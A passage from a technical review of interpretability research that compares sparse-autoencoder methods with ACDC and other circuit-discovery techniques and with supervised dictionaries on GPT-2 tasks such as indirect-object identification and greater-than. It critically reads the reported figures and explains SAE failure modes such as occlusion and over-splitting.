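- Subnetwork probing (SP) learns by gradient descent which components to keep, balancing performance against the size of the circuit.

Each of these needs a measure of how far the output has changed. It can be the task's own measure, such as the logit difference, or the KL divergence from the full model. The AUCs for selecting heads, with corrupted activations for the three older methods, are:

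| Method | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE codes, same settings for all tasks | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.915 |
| SAE codes, settings tuned for each task | 0.854 | 0.821 | 0.945 |
| ACDC, task measure | 0.777 | 0.766 | 0.938 |
| ACDC, KL divergence | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.950 |
| HISP, task measure | 0.728 | 0.631 | 0.889 |
| HISP, KL divergence | 0.668 | 0.642 | 0.881 |
| SP, task measure | 0.797 | 0.811 | 0.941 |
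| SP, KL divergence | 0.842 | 0.827 | 0.928 |

O'Neill and Bui reported that their method beat all three except on the edge-level version of docstring completion, where ACDC did better. ACDC scored 0.972 there with the task measure and 0.982 with KL divergence, while the SAE codes scored 0.914 with the common settings and 0.974 after tuning.

The table shows more exceptions than that. With KL divergence, ACDC beats the SAE codes on all three tasks. This is hard to see in O'Neill and Bui's paper because their chart averages results across the two measures, and their list of exact values includes only the task measure. They considered the task measure more comparable to their own method, which uses a single label to contrast the two sets of prompts. But Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence as the least flawed measure they tried.

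The edge-level scores aren't directly comparable with the SAE scores either. The SAE codes only had to classify heads, whereas Conmy and colleagues tested whether ACDC classified individual connections correctly. Their version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 connections.

ACDC is much less stable than the codes. Its AUC for the IOI heads drops from 0.880 to 0.424 when it uses the logit difference and replaces activations with zeros. A researcher studying an unknown circuit would not know which version of ACDC to trust. The codes don't require this choice, which O'Neill and Bui see as a fundamental advantage.

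They have to choose negative prompts instead, and that choice matters too. O'Neill and Bui tried five kinds for the greater-than task. The earlier-century prompts worked best, and prompts with the start year changed to 01, as in the original study by Hanna and colleagues, did worse. Unrelated sentences caused a considerable drop. They could see which kind worked best only because they had the published heads to check against.

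The codes did find some heads that other methods tend to miss, including both negative name movers in the IOI circuit (10.7 and 11.10). ACDC found these only at a threshold so low that it also included many heads outside the known circuit. Because a code count ignores whether a head helps or hurts the right answer, it can't show that these two heads work against it.

### Do the selected heads perform the task?

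To get a definite circuit, O'Neill and Bui chose the threshold with the best F1 score against the published heads. F1 combines the share of selected heads that are right with the share of right heads that the method selects. The resulting IOI circuit has 40 heads, so at least 14 of them are not among the published 26. The greater-than circuit has 29 heads against nine in their version of the published circuit, so at least 20 are extra. (Their main table prints 40 and 26 for both tasks, but an appendix gives the separate numbers.)

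They then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its output on a corrupted prompt:

| Heads left intact | Number (IOI) | Logit difference | Number (greater-than) | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 144 | 3.55 | 144 | 76.96% | 5.57% |
| Selected by SAE codes | 40 | 3.62 | 29 | 76.54% | 5.76% |
| Published circuit | 26 | 4.11 | 9 | 71.30% | 5.50% |
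| Random | 40 | −2.23 | 29 | −37.91% | −0.04% |
| None | 0 | −3.55 | 0 | −40.32% | −0.06% |

Both selections preserve the behaviour, and random heads don't. On IOI, O'Neill and Bui describe their circuit as slightly worse than the published one because its logit difference is lower (3.62 compared with 4.11). But if the aim is to reproduce the model, their circuit is closer, since the full model's logit difference is 3.55. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, explain that a circuit can outscore the full model when it fails to reproduce the balance between heads that help and heads that hurt.

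The figure of 4.11 is surprising, since Wang and colleagues found that the published circuit scored below the full model. Conmy and colleagues, whose code O'Neill and Bui adapted, report a logit difference of 4.11 for the full model on their prompts and 3.24 for the published circuit. The match may be a coincidence, and the two studies corrupted their prompts differently, but the number needs checking before anyone relies on it.

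On greater-than, O'Neill and Bui's circuit performs essentially the same as the full model, as their appendix correctly says, although their main text claims that it significantly surpasses the model. The circuit's probability difference is slightly lower, at 76.54% compared with 76.96%. Its cutoff sharpness is higher by only 0.19 percentage points, while individual prompts vary with a standard deviation of 7 to 8 points.

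The greater-than test is also easier than the one Hanna and colleagues ran, because all the MLPs stay intact. Hsu and colleagues measured a probability difference of 76.8% for the published heads with every MLP in place. Hanna and colleagues reported 72.7% with most MLPs ablated. Since the MLPs compute which years are valid, a test that corrupts only heads can't show whether a method has found that part of the circuit.

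Several of the extra greater-than heads are in layers 10 and 11, and O'Neill and Bui are unsure whether they do anything useful. Earlier layers process positive and negative prompts differently, so a late head receives different inputs for each, and its output can change even if the model's answer doesn't depend on that head. Ablating the head would show whether the answer depends on it, but the method gets much of its speed from avoiding ablation.

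Edge attribution patching (EAP) is also faster than ACDC, since it estimates the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), it recovered published circuits better than ACDC overall. O'Neill and Bui added heads in order of the heads' code scores and found that the resulting circuits performed at least as well as EAP circuits at every threshold.

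### How much does the SAE contribute?

O'Neill and Bui also tried a baseline without an SAE. They averaged each head's output over the positive prompts and over the negative prompts, and scored the head by the length of the difference between the two averages. This baseline did worse than the codes with 10 prompts, but with about 500 it reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and greater-than, close to the codes' 0.853 and 0.832.

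For greater-than, 10 prompts were enough to train the SAE, but counting the codes also required all 500. The SAE therefore seems to add little on this task. On IOI, 10 prompts were enough for both steps, and the SAE's main advantage is that it needs fewer examples. It makes a clearer difference on docstring completion, where the baseline got worse with more prompts.

Much of the signal therefore comes from the contrast between the two sets of prompts. The SAE is trained without labels, but the researchers supply labels when they construct the prompts and again when they count codes. This is more supervision than Kissane and colleagues had when features from web text led them to the word "and".

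Training the SAE on more prompts made it worse at finding the heads for IOI and greater-than. If the features were the model's real units, more data should have made them easier to learn. The codes may work more like rough labels for groups of similar outputs.

In a separate experiment with 100 features and greater-than prompts, O'Neill and Bui looked at what the features represent. The activations separated the centuries almost perfectly, but the order of the years within a century, which the task depends on, was much noisier. A few individual heads showed a clear division between early and late years. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that the codes may be hard to interpret. A researcher who knows that a head has many unique codes still can't tell from that whether it detects a repeated name or copies one.

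Averaging over tokens also removes token positions, which are part of the known circuit. According to *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), the 26 IOI heads belong to particular positions in the prompt. A list of heads without positions can match the published list and still leave out the order in which information moves through the sentence.

The codes also scored a perfect 1.0 on four small transformers compiled from known programs. However, O'Neill and Bui created the negative examples by altering the used and unused parts of the heads in different ways, and that difference nearly reveals the answer. Their test on induction in a two-layer model is more informative because it needs no published list of heads. As they added heads and head pairs, the KL divergence from the full model fell about as fast with the codes as with ACDC, even though only ACDC optimises for KL divergence.

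Later comparisons have left the method out. Hsu and colleagues reached an average AUC of 0.97 on the same three tasks by calculating how much each head contributes to later ones. They excluded SAE methods because they need training, and objected to the hand-made examples and the missing token positions. Their score isn't directly comparable with O'Neill and Bui's, partly because they used a list of eight heads for greater-than. Two 2026 papers also omit SAE codes. *CircuitKIT* checks six algorithms against the known IOI heads, and *S^3martCirc*, by Zheng, He and colleagues, compares its method with six baselines on IOI and an acronym task.

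## How close do SAEs come to dictionaries built with supervision?

O'Neill and Bui used an SAE to decide which heads belong to a circuit. Makelov and colleagues took the heads of the IOI circuit as given and examined the features inside them. They used labelled prompts to compute a dictionary whose features each stand for a known name or name order, and measured how far SAEs fall short of it.

In a preprint from May 2024, SAEs were clearly worse than the supervised dictionary at controlling the model. In the revised paper, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, newer kinds of SAE came close, but these were trained only on IOI prompts. SAEs trained on general text, which a researcher would need for studying an unknown behaviour, still lag well behind.

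### A dictionary made of averages

Makelov and colleagues describe each IOI prompt $p$ by its three attributes: IO, S and Pos. At a given place in the model, such as the output of head 9.9 at the last word, they approximate the activation by

$$a(p) \approx \hat{a}(p) = \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average over all prompts and the three vectors belong to the prompt's own values of the three attributes. Each vector is the average over the prompts that share a value, minus the overall average. For an indirect object $x$,

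$$u_{\text{IO}=x} = \mathbb{E}\left[a(p) \mid \text{IO}(p) = x\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[a(p)\right]$$

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the indirect object is Mary in half the prompts and John in the other half. The overall average is (1, 1), the average over the Mary prompts is (3, 1), and the average over the John prompts is (−1, 1). Subtracting the overall average from each gives the vectors (2, 0) for Mary and (−2, 0) for John. Changing Mary to John means subtracting Mary's vector and adding John's, which is the same as adding (−4, 0). An activation of (3.1, 1.9) becomes (−0.9, 1.9). The second number stays the same, so the edit preserves any information that number holds about S or Pos.

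This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction but is more restricted, because exactly three features are active on every prompt and each always has the same strength. Makelov and colleagues considered this reasonable for IOI, since a name either is the indirect object or isn't. With the 216 names in their prompts, a full dictionary has 216 + 216 + 2 = 434 vectors. They computed these dictionaries from 20,000 prompts for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the known circuit, and checked them on another 5,000.

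If activations contain no linear trace of an attribute, the average activation for each of its values approaches the overall average as the number of prompts grows, so the attribute's vectors shrink to zero. Including an irrelevant attribute therefore does little harm. If two attributes overlap, however, the averages for both include the shared information, and the reconstruction counts it twice. Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares when attributes are not independent.

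### Are the reconstructions enough, and does the model need them?

The first test replaces activations with their reconstructions. Makelov and colleagues did this for groups of heads with the same role, such as the outputs of all S-inhibition heads, because the effect of a single head is often too small to measure well. They computed

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[LD(a \leftarrow \hat{a})\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[LD\right]}$$

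where $LD$ is the logit difference, which averaged about 3.3 in the intact model.

The reverse intervention keeps only the average and the error term, $\bar{a} + (a - \hat{a})$, and the score compares its effect with that of mean ablation:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\left|LD_{\text{error}} - LD_{\text{mean}}\right|}{\left|LD_{\text{intact}} - LD_{\text{mean}}\right|}$$

For example, if mean ablation lowers the logit difference from 3.3 to 0.3 and the reverse intervention lowers it only to 0.9, the error term preserves a fifth of the effect and the score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8.

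The supervised dictionary did well on both measures. The preprint describes the task SAEs as significantly worse but "not catastrophically bad". The ICLR version calls them good, although both versions appear to report the same experiment. In both versions, the full-distribution SAEs did worse.

The sufficiency score is the more lenient of the two because it doesn't subtract a baseline. If the model can do the task without a group of heads, perhaps because backup heads take over, even a poor reconstruction of that group will score well.

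### Exchanging one feature for another

For their second test, Makelov and colleagues tried to change one attribute and leave the others alone. With the supervised dictionary, this takes one subtraction and one addition:

$$a_{\text{IO} \leftarrow x}(p) = a(p) - u_{\text{IO}=\text{IO}(p)} + u_{\text{IO}=x}$$

To judge an edit, Makelov and colleagues ran the model on a second prompt that contains the new name and patched the activation from that prompt into the original run. Edit accuracy is the share of prompts on which the edit and this patch lead to the same next token. They report that supervised edits agreed with the patch more than 80% of the time for every group of heads they tested.

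An SAE has no feature labelled "IO is Mary", and several of its features may share that role. The test therefore includes a search. If $a_s$ is the activation on the original prompt and $a_t$ the one on the target prompt, the task is to find a set $R$ of features to remove and a set $A$ to add, with at most $k$ features in total, that solve

$$\min_{R,\,A} \left\| a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i u_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i u_i - a_t \right\|_2$$

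Here $u_i$ are the feature directions, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are their activations on the original and target prompts. Finding the best solution can take impractically long, so Makelov and colleagues used a greedy algorithm. With $k = 2$, an SAE edit can exchange one feature for another, like a supervised edit.

These edits, called interpretation-agnostic, favor the SAE because the search uses the target activation and may pick different features for every prompt. Someone who wants to control a model would more likely start from what the features mean, and the interpretation-aware version of the test is closer to this. To change Mary to John, it removes the active features that best match "the indirect object is Mary" and adds those from the target prompt that best match "the indirect object is John".

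A small number of exchanged features does not guarantee a small edit. An SAE could have a separate feature for every combination of IO, S and Pos, about 93,000 in all. Exchanging one such feature would change the name, but it would also overwrite everything else. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues assign each active feature a weight, which measures its share of the reconstruction:

$$\text{weight}(i) = \frac{(f_i u_i)^{\top} (\hat{a} - b)}{\|\hat{a} - b\|_2^2}$$

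where $f_i$ is the feature's activation and $b$ the dictionary's constant. The weights of all active features sum to one. The magnitude of an edit is the total weight of the features it removes.

In the earlier example, suppose the vectors for S and Pos on a Mary prompt are (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.4). The reconstruction minus the overall average is then (2, 1), and the weights are 0.8 for IO, 0.12 for S and 0.08 for Pos. The supervised edit of IO removes a weight of 0.8. A good SAE edit should remove about the same weight. An edit that removes a weight of 1 has replaced the whole reconstruction.

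The test works better for some attributes than for others. When Makelov and colleagues edited S, the unedited model's predictions already mostly matched the patched model's, so the test could barely distinguish a good edit from a useless one. The main comparison in the ICLR version leaves out S and covers IO in the name movers' outputs and Pos in five other sets of activations.

### Does a feature's meaning fit its effect?

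The third test scores how well a feature matches a property such as "the indirect object is Mary". Precision is the share of the feature's active prompts that have the property, and recall is the share of the prompts with the property on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose Mary is the indirect object in 50 prompts, and a feature is active on 60 prompts, including 40 of those 50. Its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 score is 0.73. In most of their evaluations, Makelov and colleagues required an F1 score of at least 0.8, which guarantees that precision and recall are both at least 0.67.

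The many possible meanings considered for each feature included single names, names in a certain position ("S is Mary and comes first"), the gender usually associated with a name, and groups of up to 10 names. The score ignores how strongly a feature is active, so a feature that is weakly active on every prompt and strongly active only on the Mary prompts would get a low score, although it is informative about Mary.

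Many features in both the task SAEs and the full-distribution SAEs had clear meanings that fit the roles of the heads in the known circuit. For example, features in the induction heads' outputs indicate which name came first, and features in the name movers' outputs indicate the name to predict. Some features also kept their meaning in ordinary text. One that responds to indirect objects beginning with E is active in web text just before words that begin with E, and raises the logits of those words.

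The meaning inferred from when a feature is active could still be irrelevant to what the model does. To check this, Makelov and colleagues tested whether the model could still do the task without the features below a given F1 score, and whether it failed without those above it. For task SAEs, the features that scored at least 0.6 accounted for much of the performance. Makelov and colleagues also replaced only the high-scoring features in the name movers' outputs with their values from a prompt with a different indirect object. The model mostly produced the new name when the cutoff was 0.6, but the success rate dropped significantly at 0.7 and 0.8. Features with less clear meanings therefore carry part of the information about the name.

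A later experiment found a larger gap between what features represent and how much they affect the output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 Small's residual stream at the last word of IOI prompts and found features that respond strongly to individual names. Removing one of these features lowered the relevant logit by about 0.7, which is small compared with the average logit difference of 3.73. The model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts when fifteen were removed at once. Features that distinguished names more sharply tended to have less effect on the output (a correlation of −0.56). The fifteen features explained only 31% of the variance of the activations, compared with 99.7% for the full SAE, so information about the name probably remained elsewhere in the activation. This is one small experiment, but it suggests that an F1 score without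 an intervention is weak evidence of a feature's importance.

The supervised dictionary passes the F1 test by construction, so Makelov and colleagues gave it a harder one. They split the name movers' attention scores into contributions from pairs of supervised features, as Ge and colleagues had done with SAE features. Most pairs contributed almost nothing, and the large contributions were mainly the ones the known circuit predicts, between S and S and between Pos and Pos.

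Head 10.0 was an exception. Its queries also contain the indirect object's name, which comes from name movers 9.6 and 9.9. This lowers the head's attention to both the right name and the wrong one, so it depends on Pos to distinguish them. Wang and colleagues had put all three heads in one class, so a dictionary built from their labels still revealed a difference they had not reported.

### From falling short to nearly matching

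The preprint used vanilla SAEs, the basic design with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of activations. Edits using SAEs trained on IOI prompts could change Pos and, to a small extent, IO, but they required exchanging more features than edits using the supervised dictionary. The most successful of these edits also removed more weight, though not the whole reconstruction. Full-distribution SAEs often required changing 32 or more features before the edit had a clear effect, and edits that large sometimes removed nearly all of the weight.

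In their preprint, Makelov and colleagues trained another set of SAEs on IOI prompts as a control, with the feature directions frozen at their random starting values. These SAEs did much worse at editing than ordinary task SAEs, which shows that the learned directions matter. But they did about as well as the full-distribution SAEs, so for editing IOI attributes, directions learned from web text were no more useful than random directions with activations fitted to the task. The main text of the ICLR version keeps the frozen control but omits this comparison.

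Other ways of evaluating SAEs can miss the difference between learned and random directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs that explained as much variance as fully trained ReLU SAEs, even though their directions had to stay close to random starting values. The editing test of Makelov and colleagues is more demanding, since it did separate learned directions from random ones on IOI prompts.

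After the preprint, its first author looked for better SAEs by comparing vanilla SAEs with two newer designs in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the penalty in a vanilla SAE has the side effect of rewarding smaller activations even when the same features remain active. A gated SAE reduces this problem by computing separately which features are active and how strongly. A top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

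The newer designs did much better. The workshop paper's title says that SAEs match supervised features, but its abstract says both that they perform on par and that top-k SAEs "can almost match" them. The ICLR version calls them "competitive". In its comparison, where each edit swaps one feature for another, vanilla task SAEs remain markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, gated SAEs come closer, and top-k SAEs come closest. The match is better for interpretation-agnostic edits, where the search has access to the target activation, than for interpretation-aware ones.

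The newer SAEs also benefited from knowledge of the task in two ways. For vanilla and gated SAEs, Makelov and colleagues chose from 56 candidates at each place in the circuit, covering four sparsity settings and 14 training checkpoints. They based the choice on how close the edited activations came to those of the target prompts, so labelled prompts helped to select the SAEs, although not to train them. For the top-k SAEs, they set $k$ to 3 to match the three attributes of the supervised dictionary, but nobody would know the right number for an unknown task.

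The result still shows that training without labels can find directions that work almost as well as the averages, given the right prompts and sparsity. It refutes the conclusion, which one could have drawn in May 2024, that SAEs could not do this even under favourable conditions.

### Two more tasks

The ICLR version adds two small case studies. One uses the greater-than task, with start years from 1701 to 1720. Makelov and colleagues trained vanilla SAEs on the task's prompts and exchanged two features in the outputs of seven heads. The edited model's prediction matched the prediction from a real patch 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit.

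This sounds better than the vanilla results on IOI, but the test is easier because the start year is the only attribute being edited, so an SAE doesn't have to separate it from another one in the same activation. Makelov and colleagues also don't report the magnitude of these edits or a supervised dictionary for comparison. Their choice of heads differs slightly from the known circuit, since it includes head 6.1 and omits head 9.1, through which Dunefsky and colleagues traced the route to MLP 10.

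The other case study is more relevant to general text. It uses a four-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The prompts describe a child who loves an animal and a sport, such as cats and football, and end with "So Lily really loved both". Either the animal or the sport can come next. Makelov and colleagues measured how often the model ranks the right animal above the five other animals, and the right sport above the eight other sports.

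The unedited model ranked the correct animal first 75.9% of the time and the correct sport first 85.5% of the time. Patching in the final-layer activation from a prompt with a different animal made the model rank the new animal first 77.1% of the time. The supervised edit made the new animal rank first 73% of the time, and accuracy for the unchanged sport was still 82.8%. Top-k SAEs trained on the whole TinyStories dataset, with 32 or 64 active features, reconstructed the activations well, but changing two to eight of their features did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised edit.

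### Supervised dictionaries without a known circuit

The original method requires a circuit that someone has already mapped and a separate SAE for every query, key, value and output in it. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) avoided both requirements, which let them test public SAEs on a new task and larger models.

To find where a model represents an attribute, they take pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute. For every connection between two attention heads, they estimate how much the output would change if the connection carried the activation from the other prompt:

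$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\nabla L_{\text{clean}} + \nabla L_{\text{corr}}\right)$$

Here $e$ is what the connection carries on each prompt, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to $e$. They average the estimates over 250 pairs and keep the highest-scoring connections, up to 300 in GPT-2 Small and 1,600 in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They check this selection with mean ablation, then fit a supervised dictionary by least squares at the heads that remain.

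Venhoff and colleagues also avoid training an SAE for each head. Every head writes to the residual stream, so a good dictionary for the stream should contain the directions that matter in each head's output. For a given head, they take the residual stream features that are active on a prompt and keep those whose directions align with the head's output at least as well as the average active feature does. They then use least squares to fit new activations for these features, so that the weighted sum of the features approximates the head's output.

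On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 for sufficiency and necessity, and more than 90% of its edits succeeded. This confirms that the method can work without prior knowledge of the circuit. Venhoff and colleagues compared the supervised dictionary with two public SAEs, which have about 32,000 and 128,000 features. Both were worse at reconstruction and gave limited control. For S and Pos, even 16 edits did not change the predictions significantly. Editing IO worked to some extent with the larger SAE but not with the smaller one.

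They also tested an induction task, in which the model has to continue a repeated sequence, on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The supervised dictionaries again did well, with scores above 0.9 and edit success above 80%. The SAEs came closest in Gemma-2-2B. For one group of connections there, 16 edits raised the share of correct predictions from zero to between 40 and 50%. With two edits, the SAE with 65,000 features succeeded on 25% of examples and the one with 16,000 on about 5%. Larger dictionaries were generally better in the other models too.

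Some of the gap may come from the method rather than the SAEs. These SAEs were built to reconstruct the whole residual stream, but the test replaces their usual activations with new ones for a single head. A direction easy to miss in the full residual stream may be prominent in one head's output, and an SAE trained on that output might find it.

### Is the difference due to the design or the training data?

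For the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues trained gated and top-k SAEs only on IOI prompts. The SAEs they trained on general text were all vanilla. Their results therefore can't show whether a top-k SAE trained on general text would have matched the supervised dictionaries.

SAGE gives part of the answer, although Venhoff and colleagues do not discuss it in these terms. Their two GPT-2 dictionaries appear to be the top-k SAEs that OpenAI released in these sizes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured 32.0 active features per token in OpenAI's dictionaries of both sizes, as expected with $k = 32$. If they are the same dictionaries, top-k SAEs trained on general text have already been tested on IOI editing and did poorly.

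| Design | Trained on the task's prompts | Trained on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | IOI: adequate reconstruction, weak control | IOI: worse reconstruction, often 32 or more features per edit |
| Gated | IOI: close to the supervised dictionary | no comparison with a supervised dictionary |
| Top-k | IOI: closest to the supervised dictionary, with 3 active features | IOI: weak control, with 32 active features; TinyStories task: weaker than supervised edits |

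In the table, training data seems to matter more than design, but the SAEs behind the two top-k results for IOI also differ in other ways. Those with three active features worked directly on the activations of individual heads, while those with 32 worked on the residual stream. Sparsity alone could explain part of the difference in results, because swapping two of three active features can change far more than swapping two of 32. Makelov and colleagues also noticed that their sparser full-distribution SAEs generally did better on IOI, even when they were worse by other measures.

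The quality of the full-distribution SAEs is also uncertain. Makelov and colleagues trained each one on 250 million activations, but between 20 and 90% of the features in each SAE were almost never active. Measured against mean ablation, most of these SAEs preserved between 40 and 90% of the model's predictive ability on web text. The researchers say they didn't tune the SAEs exhaustively and that better ones are probably possible. Isolating the effect of the data would require training top-k SAEs on the same heads' outputs over general text, with several values of $k$. No published study appears to have done this.

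The ranking of the designs may also change on general text. Delisle and Tan trained several kinds of SAE on encyclopedia articles, several times each, with different random starting values. In GPT-2, an average of 5.5% of the 50 most important features in a top-k SAE reappeared in another run, compared with 100% for SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on activations. They attribute the low overlap to a few extremely large activations, which cause about 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer to lie along one direction. A top-k SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, and these features dominate the ranking by importance.

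Delisle and Tan also tested whether such features can control subject-verb agreement. They chose five of the 50 most important features and replaced their activations with those from a sentence whose subject had changed between singular and plural. An edit succeeded if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are", and if editing the same features didn't switch it when only another noun had changed. In GPT-2, edits with the top-k SAE never succeeded. Leaving out the features aligned with the dominant direction raised the success rate to 9.0% in GPT-2 and 31.9% in the larger Pythia-1.4B. In Gemma-2-2B, which has a less dominant direction, the rate was 64 to 65% with or without this correction. These results show that a few features from SAEs trained on general text can sometimes control a model, and that the results for GPT-2 may not carry over to other models. The experiment didn't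 include a supervised dictionary, so it doesn't show how much better an edit could do.

### Do the labels assume the answer?

The researchers chose the attributes in the supervised dictionary: IO, S and Pos. GPT-2 might use different attributes to do the task, and an SAE that found those would then score lower because they didn't match the researchers' choices. Makelov and colleagues call this the central limitation of their approach, since the target activations in the editing test depend on the chosen attributes.

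Makelov and colleagues reply in part that the attributes are not arbitrary. Wang and colleagues found them by intervening on the model, and other choices did no better. When Makelov and colleagues labelled the prompts by their first, second and third name instead, the reconstructions did not approximate the model's behaviour well. They also tried attributes that combine each name with its position, so that "Mary" could have different vectors in first and second place. The resulting vectors largely reproduced the simpler dictionary, which has separate vectors for names and position.

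Makelov and colleagues also designed the tests so that an SAE can pass without having the same features as the supervised dictionary. The sufficiency and necessity scores don't use the labels when applied to an SAE. In the editing test, an SAE might represent a name with one feature for its usual gender and another for the individual name. Swapping Mary's features for John's could still change Mary to John, even if neither of Mary's features points in the same direction as her supervised vector. The researchers add that people are likely to want to control recognisable attributes like these, so a dictionary that can't change them is less useful even if it is faithful to the model.

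These are good reasons to treat a low score as evidence that an SAE is inconvenient for controlling names and their order, but weaker reasons to treat it as evidence that the SAE has misrepresented the model. The results also depend heavily on the choice of attributes, as both versions of the paper acknowledge, and the prompts come from only three templates.

There is little need for an SAE if the only goal is to control a known attribute. The supervised edit from Mary to John adds the difference between two averages and requires no dictionary training. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of methods for steering models, concludes that SAEs are not competitive with simpler baselines for this purpose. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends trying such directions before turning to an SAE, and says the case for SAEs is stronger where a reusable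 set of fine-grained features helps researchers discover something.

The position signal is an example of such a discovery. All three templates that Makelov and colleagues used join the two names with "and", so the supervised vectors for Pos would be the same whether GPT-2 represented the order of the names or their relation to "and". A supervised dictionary can separate the two only if a researcher thinks of the distinction and writes prompts that test it. Kissane and colleagues thought of the distinction because of features in an SAE trained on general text, the kind that does worst in the editing test.

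## Why do SAEs split or miss the variables a task uses?

Two failures help explain the weak editing results, and both occur in the IOI circuit in the queries of name mover 10.0 at the last word. These queries carry IO, S and Pos at once. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on them and found features for most IO names, very few for S names, and ten or more for Pos, which has only two values. They call the missing S features occlusion and the surplus Pos features over-splitting, and reproduced both in artificial data. The evidence suggests that occlusion is a fault of the SAE. Over-splitting is harder to judge because it could also reflect how GPT-2 stores the information.

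### A longer vector hides a shorter one

Both names matter in these queries, since ablating either attribute changes the logit difference by about 0.5. To rule out badly chosen settings, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on 100,000 prompts for up to 6,000 passes through the data. The dictionaries had up to 8,192 features, although the supervised dictionary needs only 434. They then counted the names for which some feature had an F1 score of at least 0.5:

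| Sparsity penalty λ | IO names, 1,024 features | IO names, 8,192 features | S names, 1,024 features | S names, 8,192 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 63% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

No setting produced features for more than 22 of the 216 S names.

In the supervised dictionary for these queries, the IO vectors are slightly longer than the S vectors. To test whether length was the cause, Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the IO vector from each activation before training:

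$$a_\alpha(p) = a(p) - \alpha\, u_{\text{IO}=\text{IO}(p)}$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs found fewer IO names and steadily more S names. The S vectors did not change, so the S information that the SAEs missed at lower $\alpha$ was already present.

The toy model reproduces only the difference in length between the IO and S vectors. Each artificial activation is the sum of two random vectors, one from a set whose vectors match the average length of the IO vectors and one from a set whose vectors match that of the S vectors. SAEs easily learned one feature for each longer vector but had more trouble with the shorter ones. This gap appears at a strict F1 threshold of 0.9 but disappears at lower thresholds. In GPT-2 the gap is large even at 0.5, so length probably doesn't explain all of it.

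The training loss gives a reason why length matters. Suppose a vector of length $r$ is at right angles to everything else in the activation. Leaving it out costs $r^2$ in reconstruction error. Including it with activation $f$ costs $(r-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = r - \lambda/2$. The saving is then

$$r^2 - \left(\lambda r - \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = \left(r - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

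With $\lambda = 1$, encoding a vector of length 1.2 lowers the loss by 0.49 and encoding one of length 1 lowers it by 0.25, so a 20% difference in length nearly doubles the reduction. But both reductions are positive, so this calculation doesn't explain why an SAE with thousands of spare features would leave S out altogether. Overlap between the name vectors may explain more of it. The queries have only 64 dimensions, too few for 432 name vectors to all be at right angles to each other, and the longer IO vectors interfere more with detecting S than the S vectors do with detecting IO.

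### Ten features for two values

Each Pos feature in the same queries is active on a small group of prompts that share a name order, and the groups overlap little. Makelov and colleagues found no clear meaning in the groups. When they compared SAEs trained from different random starting points and on different prompts, the Pos features resembled each other more than expected by chance, so overfitting to one training run can't be the whole explanation.

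For the toy model, they drew activations from two equally likely clouds of points in 100 dimensions:

$$a = \pm\mu + n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{100}), \qquad \|\mu\|_2 = 2$$

A person would describe these data with one on-off variable, the sign of $\mu$. More than 95% of the points can be assigned to the right cloud. An SAE limited to two features learns one feature per cloud when $\lambda$ is between 1 and 3.

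Makelov and colleagues compared the best two-feature solution with an untrained SAE that had 1,000 features. They drew its directions at random from the same two clouds and tuned only their scale. The random SAE had a lower total loss at every penalty they tried, up to the point where the two-feature solution was active on fewer than 2% of the points. They estimated the loss for unlimited data, so more training examples would not change the outcome. When they trained SAEs with many features, those SAEs also used many of them.

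This happens because most of each activation is noise. Its average squared length is 104, of which 100 comes from $n$. Two features along $\pm\mu$ can account for at most 5, with 4 from $\mu$ and 1 from the noise in that direction. Additional features can reconstruct some of the remaining 99. With the bias Makelov and colleagues used and the largest scale they tried, each random feature would be active on roughly 3% of the points in its own cloud and 0.4% of those in the other. It would look much like the Pos features in GPT-2, which are active on a small part of one group for no obvious reason.

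A smooth variable can cause splitting too. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs trained on points around a circle could slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with many features, each active on a short stretch. The paper warns that this may come at the expense of rarer features. If so, over-splitting one variable could cause an SAE to miss another.

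### One feature for every combination

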